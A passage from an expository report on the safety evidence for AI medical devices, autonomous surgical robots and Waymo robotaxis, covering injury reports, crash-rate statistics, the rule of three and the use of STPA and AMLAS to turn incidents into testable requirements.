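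Even a real rise in risk wouldn't prove that the trained component was at fault. Acclarent described software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path between two points specified by the physician". Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed the instrument in the wrong position, which normally depends on tracking and registration rather than on these features. The learned feature could still have contributed if the same update changed tracking or registration, or if a surgeon followed a route the software had drawn through mislabelled anatomy. In some of the operations, the surgeon may not have used the feature.

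The two strokes are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because the lawsuits name the same surgeon in both operations, so the product isn't the only thing the cases have in common. This doesn't imply that the surgeon made a mistake. He was also a paid consultant to Acclarent and, according to one suit, had warned the company about unresolved problems before it added AI. Reuters couldn't establish whether he had.

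The reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi, but neither they nor the manufacturer's denial establishes whether its AI injured anyone. An investigator would need the software version, the registration data, the recorded path of the instrument and a record of whether the learned feature was on. A hospital group with enough operations could also compare injury rates with the feature on and off, for similar patients in the same years.

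### Reports on other AI devices

Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 medical devices that use AI. At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The share involving AI failures could be higher than 8%, since a reporter may describe a wrong result without mentioning software, or lower, since many software problems have nothing to do with a trained model.

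At least 16 reports alleged that the AI in Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with the data display or to user confusion, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. An outside researcher could therefore count anywhere from one to 16 AI failures.

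Tuoi Tre News also cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some makers sold AI devices with faults that more testing might have found, though a recall can also concern a device's battery or label.

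### A robot that clips and cuts by itself

In an autonomous robot, a trained model can choose the movements. The best-known experiment is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used pig gallbladders outside the body. Its software controlled a research version of the da Vinci during one phase of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips shut and cuts an artery and a tube that carries bile.

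The software learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, from 34 gallbladders. The phase has 17 steps, in which the robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on the first tube, cuts it, and does the same to the second, returning to a starting position after each clip or cut. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident controlled the robot during the recordings. In some recordings, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected it, so that the software would also learn to recover from errors.

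To get many demonstrations from each organ, the assistants used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. Only the last demonstration of each cut divided the tube, which gives at most 68 real cuts from 34 organs. For the other demonstrations, the researchers altered the recorded motion so that the scissors appeared to close fully. The software therefore had thousands of examples of how to approach a tube but few of how tissue responds when it is cut.

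The trained software has two parts. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five latest images from the endoscope and chooses the next step. It also decides whether the robot needs to correct itself, and if so gives an instruction such as "move the right arm to the right". A second model turns the instruction and the camera images into movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time.

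The robot nevertheless completed all 17 steps on all eight test organs, none of which it had seen in training. People reloaded clips and changed tools, but nobody had to intervene in the surgery itself. The robot corrected itself an average of about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. Videos on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the gripper missing the gallbladder, and the clip applier overshooting its target or reaching for both tubes at once, before the planner corrects these errors. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer.

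A planner that chooses the wrong correction 30% of the time can still succeed because it can correct the mistake three seconds later. Moving the gripper left instead of right loses only a few seconds. This works only for mistakes that the robot can undo, and it cannot undo cutting the wrong tube. An average accuracy that combines gripper movements with cuts is therefore a poor measure of safety.

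### What eight organs leave untested

Eight successes in eight attempts are impressive for a 17-step task, but eight attempts are too few to measure the rate of rare failures. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in three, even for organs prepared in the same way. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one operation in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 operations without a failure.

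The preparation also removed some of the hardest work. For the training organs, people had already cut away the surrounding tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the tissues because of unusual anatomy, such as a branching artery or an artery that crossed the bile duct. Surgeons remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year in the United States, so if human anatomy were unusual as often, about 75,000 of those patients would have it. Even without exclusions, eight randomly chosen organs would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of including no unusual one, so a trial meant to test unusual anatomy has to select such organs deliberately.

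An organ outside the body doesn't bleed. The researchers tested their software with red dye, which it had not encountered in training, and it still performed well. This is useful evidence that it can handle a change of colour. But blood from a cut artery would keep flowing until it hid the tubes, and the robot would have to stop clipping and control the bleeding, which none of the 17 steps covers.

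A living patient also breathes, which moves the gallbladder. During the training recordings, a third robot arm and a rack held the organ in place and the endoscope stayed still. The robot carries out 20 to 30 small planned steps of motion before it calculates more. If it runs these steps at the recordings' rate of 30 readings a second, they take between two-thirds of a second and a second. If the gallbladder moved 10 millimetres up and down with each four-second breath, it could shift by 5 millimetres in two-thirds of a second, enough for a clip to miss a tube a few millimetres wide. The staff could briefly pause the ventilator for each clip, or the software could be trained on moving organs, but either solution would need its own test.

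### Trials in live animals

Researchers have begun to test autonomous surgical robots in live animals. In 2022 a robot called STAR operated on four live pigs, but it needed marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that control software trained in a simulator performed several surgical tasks in a live animal. In December 2025 the Chinese robot Toumai clipped and cut a pig's bile duct. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) says the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected the rest. This was one operation, and the published account doesn't specify which steps failed at first.

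In the most informative trial so far, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a model on these recordings and used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. The robot completed three of the four operations. With so few animals, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

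The robot's software included a second model that was supposed to recognise the phase of the operation from the video. That model failed with the endoscope used in the live operations, so the surgeon had to select each phase by pressing a key. A hospital may change its endoscopes for many ordinary reasons. For this robot, a different camera was a triggering condition, and the team could have missed it by testing only with the camera that had supplied the training data.

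The researchers had also recorded practice operations on dead rabbits, but initial training on those recordings changed no decisions in the live operations. In a simulator, they compared 31 designs, and those with smaller errors on recorded data tended to behave less safely when they controlled the robot. A model's movements change its next inputs, so a small error can lead it into situations that no surgeon demonstrated. Prediction models for cars have a similar weakness.

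Yee and colleagues required more than the trained model's output before the most dangerous action, cutting tissue with an electric current. The current could flow only if the model's signal exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator allowed it. Each check is simple enough to test separately. Together they would prevent many accidental activations, but they can't detect whether the closed jaws are holding the wrong tissue.

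*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that detects an injury, sucks away the blood and seals the wound with heat. The researchers tested it on spleens outside the body, pumping fluid through them to imitate bleeding. This is closer to surgery than red dye, but the spleens didn't move with a patient's breathing. The paper notes that breathing would cause difficulties for an earlier technique that detects motion in the video.

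### Handing the operation back

Axel Krieger, one of the researchers behind SRT-H, told Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand. Nobody had to in the eight operations, so the experiment did not test a takeover. The surgeon would have to recognise a mistake before the scissors closed, and might have less than a second if the robot approached the wrong tube at normal speed.

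The robot could instead wait for the surgeon's approval before each action it can't undo. The SRT-H procedure has eight such actions, six clips and two cuts. The robot already pauses for staff to load clips and change tools, so eight more pauses would add little time. The surgeon could still approve a wrong cut out of habit after hundreds of correct ones. A trial could measure this risk by having the robot occasionally aim at the wrong tube on an organ outside the body and counting how often the surgeon stops it.

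## What crash rates and human comparisons can show

Eight gallbladder operations without a failure were too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly one in three. The same arithmetic determines what we can conclude from the more than 270 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars have covered.

### From counts to rates

A crash rate is a number of events divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened, such as miles, deliveries or operations. A fair comparison counts the same kind of event on both sides. According to Waymo's safety data web page, American police reports for 2022 cover 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous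 Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Using that baseline would make a robotaxi fleet's crash rate look nearly twice as high relative to human drivers as it is, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

Luck also affects the count. If a fleet has four crashes, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run average over the same distance is about 1 to 10. With 400 crashes, the interval is about 362 to 441, or roughly 10% either side of the count.

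### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well once n exceeds about 30, but it is too crude for eight operations, where it gives 37.5% instead of the exact 31%.

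Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

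Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below human drivers' rate, it would need to drive about 7 billion miles to have an even chance of proving any difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, far more than they could drive before selling the cars.

A requirement for one situation is easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, a tester needs

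n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

encounters without a failure. If the car fails once, the number rises to about 4,740. The encounters also have to be varied. Driving past the same bus at the same stop 2,995 times would reveal little about other buses, streets or light.

### When the software changes

The formula assumes that p stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, says in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the inference holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

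Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The software that made its cars drive past stopped school buses came out on 20 August, so the fleet had driven none of those miles with it.

On the strictest view, each software release must build its safety record from zero. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, an increase of about 4 million miles a week. If Waymo released new software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate.

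That view is too strict, because most releases change little of the car's behaviour. But a company that wants to count the miles driven by earlier versions as evidence of safety has to show that the new version is no worse, and retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

A car's safety can change with new roads as well as with new software. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car moving between fast and slow driving, on open road and at intersections, and found that its safety could vary considerably between these conditions. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence of safety on freeways.

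Simulation can speed up retesting enough for a developer to repeat it for every release. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes making dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common in simulated traffic and then correcting for it. If a dangerous cut-in happens 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

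### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
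|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| *Injury crashes by type:* | | | |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
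| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by standard methods for counts of rare events. For three serious crashes, the exact interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 expected crashes is right, this is a reduction of between about 85% and 99%, which is too large to be explained by chance.

Waymo counts deaths in its serious injury category rather than separately, because it considers its mileage too small to compare death rates reliably.

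The benchmark uses police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to account for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, set out the method.

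### How much the benchmark matters

Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. But the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's rate is 71% lower than the benchmark in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the main independent study, reverses this order. It found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. The human drivers it used for comparison in the San Francisco area had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the rate in Waymo's benchmark.

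The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is better for comparing its cars with the human driving they replace, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco would be 47% lower than even the lower human figure, so we can be much more confident that its rate is below the human rate than about the size of the gap.

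### Criticisms and replies

Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people can get hurt. Teoh and colleagues compared 64 Waymo crashes with human ones and found that the Waymo was empty in 31. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless-car crashes above a severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only crashes in which the driverless car was occupied raised its share to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

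Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison is the stronger answer because it shows the same 82% reduction as the injury comparison. Empty cars may exaggerate the reduction in injuries somewhat, but they can't account for most of it.

Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than this average doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Those are good reasons to use the average, but a company can't then claim that its cars match a careful driver.

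Newer safety equipment explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers, though older cars may also make the human figures worse. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, which can hide a bad release. The company responds that splitting the results would leave too few crashes in each group to draw a firm conclusion. This is true of serious injuries, but a company can measure hard braking or illegal passes much sooner.

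### What independent studies found

Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They did not rely on Waymo's benchmark, but they used Waymo's mileage for the comparison with human drivers because other companies published little or none.

Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a rate ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The interval for being hit from behind was 0.35 to 1.03, which is consistent with no difference. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Three crashes were too few to show whether Waymo was safer or more dangerous than human drivers around cyclists.

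There were no deaths in the 50 million miles studied. At the human rate in the same data, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time by chance.

Jang's study compares types of crash, which requires no mileage data, so it covers all companies that report driverless crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half that for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. These results fit Waymo's large reductions in intersection crashes, but they can't show whether the other companies' vehicles crash less often overall than human drivers.

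The study also found a weakness in the reports' narratives, which the companies write. Jang used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact points instead to determine which vehicle had struck the other.

### A good average with a serious defect

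A hypothetical fleet shows how a low injury rate can hide a dangerous fault. The fleet drives 100 million miles and meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles. It illegally passes the bus in 5% of encounters, compared with 0.5% for human drivers. One in 500 of these passes injures a child. The other injury rates match those in Waymo's comparison.

| Over 100 million miles | Human drivers | Fleet |
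|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes away from school buses | 377 | 67 |
| Encounters with a stopped school bus | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Illegal passes | 50 | 500 |
| Children injured | 0.1 | 1 |
| All injury crashes | 377.1 | 68 |

The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with or without the defect, even though the defect makes it ten times as dangerous as they are around school buses. The defect adds one crash, which is impossible to notice because chance alone would move the total up or down by about eight. But a tester who watched 59 encounters with school buses would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one illegal pass.

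Waymo's school bus violations involved no reported collisions, so they did not affect its injury rates. After one violation was filmed, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet had driven 100 million miles.

A defect like this doesn't cancel the fleet's benefit either. In the invented example, if a regulator took the whole fleet off the road and human drivers replaced it, there would be about 309 more injury crashes over the next 100 million miles. Keeping the cars away from school buses until a repair is ready would remove the danger from the defect while giving up much less of that benefit.

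### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car drove away from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after dropping off a passenger. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a 9-year-old got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road, passing between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front-right headlight, causing minor injuries.

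Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model. Waymo says the difference demonstrates its safety benefit.

This is a counterfactual comparison. The model estimates what would have happened in the same scene if a sober human driver who was looking at the danger had replaced the robotaxi. The result depends on when that driver could first see the child, how quickly they would react and how hard they would brake. It also depends on their speed on arrival, and Waymo's comparison puts the human "in this same situation".

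Waymo's announcement gives only one of the inputs, the car's speed, but a rough reconstruction shows how much the approach speed matters. If every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the human needs 1.1 seconds to react, the child must have become visible 9.7 metres ahead for the human to hit her at 14 mph. The calculation ignores the child's movement after she became visible.

| Driver | Approach speed | Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
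|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | 0.8 seconds | 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 1.1 seconds | 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 1.1 seconds | 8 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | 1.1 seconds | Stops 1.7 metres short |

On these assumptions, Waymo's advantage comes from braking 0.3 seconds earlier. A human who approached 5 mph more slowly would have avoided the child despite the slower reaction. A slower car would also have arrived later, and the child had crossed most of the Waymo's width when it hit her, so even a short delay might have let her get clear.

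Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model starts when the danger becomes visible, so it leaves out any caution the driver should have shown earlier. He would compare the car with a "careful and competent" driver, who slows down near a school at drop-off time because a child may run out. Koopman also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

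NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which gave plenty of reason for caution. In Waymo's favour, the car was well below the 25 mph limit. But the collision happened only about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone, where children crossing the road were still at risk.

Waymo's claim about reaction time is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a good human driver would have hit the child. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was driven cautiously enough, and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

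The crash also counts against Waymo in its own comparison, presumably as one of its seven pedestrian injuries. Having seven such injuries when 93 were expected is much better evidence of Waymo's overall safety than a model of one collision. But to improve how its cars behave near schools, engineers need to study in detail how this car drove as it approached the collision.

### Exposure data for drones and surgical robots

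No figures comparable to Waymo's are available for delivery drones or surgical robots. If a particular kind of harm had never happened, the rule of three would give the tightest upper limit on its rate that the published totals could support.

| System | Published use | 95% upper bound after no events |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars | 271.3 million miles | 1.1 per 100 million miles |
| Zipline drones | More than 2.5 million deliveries | 1 in 830,000 deliveries |
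| Wing drones | Almost 500,000 deliveries | About 1 in 170,000 deliveries |
| Amazon drones | About 16,000 deliveries | 1 in 5,300 deliveries |
| SRT-H surgical robot | 8 pig gallbladders | 31% of operations |
| TruDi navigation system | No published count | Not possible to calculate |

Deliveries are a poor unit for comparing drones' crash rates. A delivery flight may cover one mile or ten, over fields or houses, and the danger to people on the ground depends on the distance and the route. Operators could publish flight hours, distances and the number of descents into backyards. The number of descents matters most for Amazon, whose drones have hit cables while climbing away from customers' homes.

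Choosing a human benchmark is also harder for delivery drones. The natural alternative is a van, but a van may carry 100 parcels on one trip, so a fair comparison should use the van's risk per parcel.

Researchers have estimated the number of operations done with surgeon-driven robots, but the FDA's reports are too incomplete to calculate a rate of harm. Comparisons with other surgery can also mislead, because if surgeons choose the robot for healthier patients, those patients will die less often even if the robot makes surgery no safer.

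Hospitals can solve this problem in a way that robotaxi companies can't, because they know how many operations they perform and can randomly assign suitable patients to surgery with or without the robot. To test software that guides the surgeon, they could randomly switch the learned feature on or off and record every injury in both groups. Such a trial would measure average harm but could miss a rare fault. If the software mislabelled an artery in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that the error never occurred in a group of 500 patients treated with it.

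## How an incident becomes a safety requirement

A trial with 500 patients may never encounter an error that affects one patient in 1,000, but a single well-documented incident can reveal it. To prevent a repeat, engineers have to turn the incident into a requirement they can test. They establish the facts, name the hazard, find the triggering condition and the assumption that failed, and decide which other situations belong to the same class. Then they write the requirement, assign it to a component or to the people running the service, choose a test and a threshold, and monitor the result in use.

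No single standard covers all these steps, so engineers have to combine several. Waymo's school bus defect is a good example because the company described the fault in more detail than most companies do.

### From the facts to the hazard

Engineers first need to separate what a machine did from explanations of why it did it. Citations and video establish that Waymo cars drove past school buses that were signalling them to stop. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed this to the software wrongly inferring that the car was blocking the bus. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the logs. If it is wrong, a requirement on the prediction model will lead engineers to change the wrong part. A requirement on the whole car's behaviour would still be valid, so engineers should write that one first.

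System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control and not only as failures of parts, can be used to name the hazard. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and that the designers can control and want to prevent. "An automated car passes a school bus that is signalling it to stop" is a hazard. "A child runs into the road" is not, because no designer controls the child, and "The predictor was wrong" is a cause of a hazard. Inverting the school bus hazard gives a first safety constraint, that the car must not pass a school bus that is signalling it to stop.

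This wording doesn't mention prediction, so it also covers the car in Austin that passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In STPA, analysts draw the system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be software or a person, sends commands, receives feedback and relies on an internal picture of the situation, the process model. Analysts then check each command for four ways it could create a hazard. The table shows these four ways for a car's command to stay stopped and a drone's command to switch off its motors.

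| Problem with the command | Car: stay stopped | Drone: switch off motors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Car never stops for a signalling bus | Motors keep running after landing, and the drone takes off again |
| Given when it is unsafe | Car stops in a fast lane for a parked, empty bus | Motors stop at 217 feet |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Car stops only after passing the bus's door | Motors stop just before touchdown |
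| Ends too soon or lasts too long | Car stops, then drives on while the stop arm is out | Doesn't apply to a single switch-off command |

Waymo's fault belongs in the last row. A tester who checked only whether the car stopped for a school bus would have passed a car that stopped and then drove on.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, especially in software. Leveson developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence, so the claim needs independent support. STPA considers only the worst case. It can identify a dangerous command but not estimate how often the software will give it.

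### The trigger and the failed assumption

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard on weak performance and faulty specification, defines a triggering condition as one that activates an underlying weakness, called a functional insufficiency. Some weaknesses cause dangerous behaviour only in combination with others, as the wrong prediction and the wrong ranking of priorities did in the school bus defect.

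Engineers should write down each assumption behind the design as a sentence that could be false. The design here probably relied on the assumptions that the software can tell when the car is blocking a priority vehicle and that a car in that position should always move. The second assumption would be wrong even if the software's predictions were perfect, because a car blocking a school bus must still wait while children are crossing.

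The exact triggering condition isn't public, because Waymo's filing refers only to "certain circumstances". With the logs, an engineer could compare encounters where the car waited with those where it drove on. The difference might be the car's distance from the bus, its angle or the presence of another priority vehicle.

### How far to generalise

A requirement written after an incident can fit that incident too closely. In Warsaw in September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway, and its software blocked reverse thrust for nine seconds because too little weight was pressing on the wheels. Two people died. Thomas (2018) notes that the software worked as designed, and that Airbus responded by lowering the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

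In 2012, according to Leveson and Thomas, a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and its wheel switches did not register the landing, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, increased engine power and accelerated off the runway into an embankment. A new threshold for one Airbus model could not have helped another manufacturer's aircraft. The more useful lesson was that both designs wrongly assumed an aircraft on the ground always presses firmly on its wheels.

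For the school bus defect, a useful class covers situations where the car is under an order to stay stopped but something prompts its software to move it. Examples are an officer's raised hand, a closed level crossing, and a red light with a fire engine waiting behind. "A Waymo car beside a bus in Atlanta" would be too narrow, and "the car shall never move when it is unsafe" would be too vague to test. The class only tells engineers which situations to examine. The right response may differ between them, since local rules may let a driver edge forward for the fire engine.

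They should also work backwards from the hazard to causes that haven't occurred yet. For example, a camera frame may capture the flashing lights during the dark part of their cycle, or a lorry may hide the stop arm. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists delayed feedback and conflicting commands from a second controller among the causes to check. For a robotaxi, the second controller could be a remote assistant.

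### A requirement set for school buses

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) turns an unsafe command into a requirement that a controller "shall" or "shall not" give a certain command under a stated condition. The requirements below follow that form where possible. Their numbers are invented and not Waymo's.

| Level | Requirement | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | After it stops or begins to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, the car shall not pass the bus until it has detected that both signals have ended, unless a police officer directs it past | Whole system, including remote assistance |
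| Prediction | Near a signalling school bus, the software shall wrongly infer that the car is blocking a vehicle in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters | Prediction model |
| Priority | Making way for another vehicle shall never outrank staying stopped for a signalling school bus | Planner |
| Data | The test data shall include at least 30 encounters for each combination of listed conditions, from school districts that did not supply training data | Data team |
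| Regression test | Before each release, the complete software shall handle 3,000 varied encounters without an illegal pass, and shall not repeat any known violation when testers replay it | Release team |
| Service | If the fleet makes three illegal passes in a week, it shall stay away from school bus routes at school times until engineers find the cause | Operations |

The vehicle rule needs local versions because state laws differ on whether oncoming traffic on a divided road must stop. The requirement to stop still applies if the camera loses sight of the lights.

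The prediction and priority requirements protect against each other's failures. If the predictor is wrong in 1 in 100 encounters and the planner misapplies its priority in 1 in 100, the car drives on in 1 in 10,000, provided the two failures are independent. But if perception doesn't recognise the stop arm, the predictor may forecast that the bus will move and the planner won't apply the priority, so requirements for detecting lights and arms are also needed.

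Suppose the data team lists three directions of approach, three light levels, three kinds of weather, a clear or partly hidden bus, and another priority vehicle present or absent. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, and 30 encounters with each would total 3,240. If a fleet drove 4 million miles a week and met a signalling bus every 10,000 miles, it would have 400 encounters a week. It would reach 3,240 in about eight weeks, but mostly in ordinary conditions. A combination that occurred in one encounter in 1,000 would take 75 weeks to appear 30 times, so the team would have to stage or simulate it.

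The regression test has to run the complete software, because a test of the predictor alone could have missed Waymo's fault. The figure of 3,000 comes from the rule of three and corresponds to a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A car that never moved again would also pass, so the test needs a second requirement, such as that in 99% of encounters the car drives on within five seconds of the signals ending. Testers should replace some of the scenarios for each release, because engineers may otherwise gradually adjust the software to the test.

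### Thresholds for a trained component

To set a threshold for a trained model, engineers have to translate a safe outcome for the car into a measurable property of the model's output. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS, first published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method's six stages are defining the learned component's role in the system's safety, writing the component's requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers add evidence to a safety case for the component.

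In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the early stages for a stop sign detector. They start from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many signs the car will meet. They then require the detector to recognise a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

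The distance is reasonable for city driving, because a car that begins to brake at 80 metres can stop from about 40 mph at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. But at ten frames a second, a 1% false detection rate allows 360 false stop signs an hour, so the planner can't brake whenever a sign is detected in only one frame. The 95% is an average, so the requirement also needs a limit on consecutive misses of the same sign.

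Paterson and colleagues next combine the three requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a common score for object detectors. Because a single score can obscure a trade-off between missed signs and false detections, they require developers to show that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. The detector must also reach that score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels can be combined in 1,728 ways.

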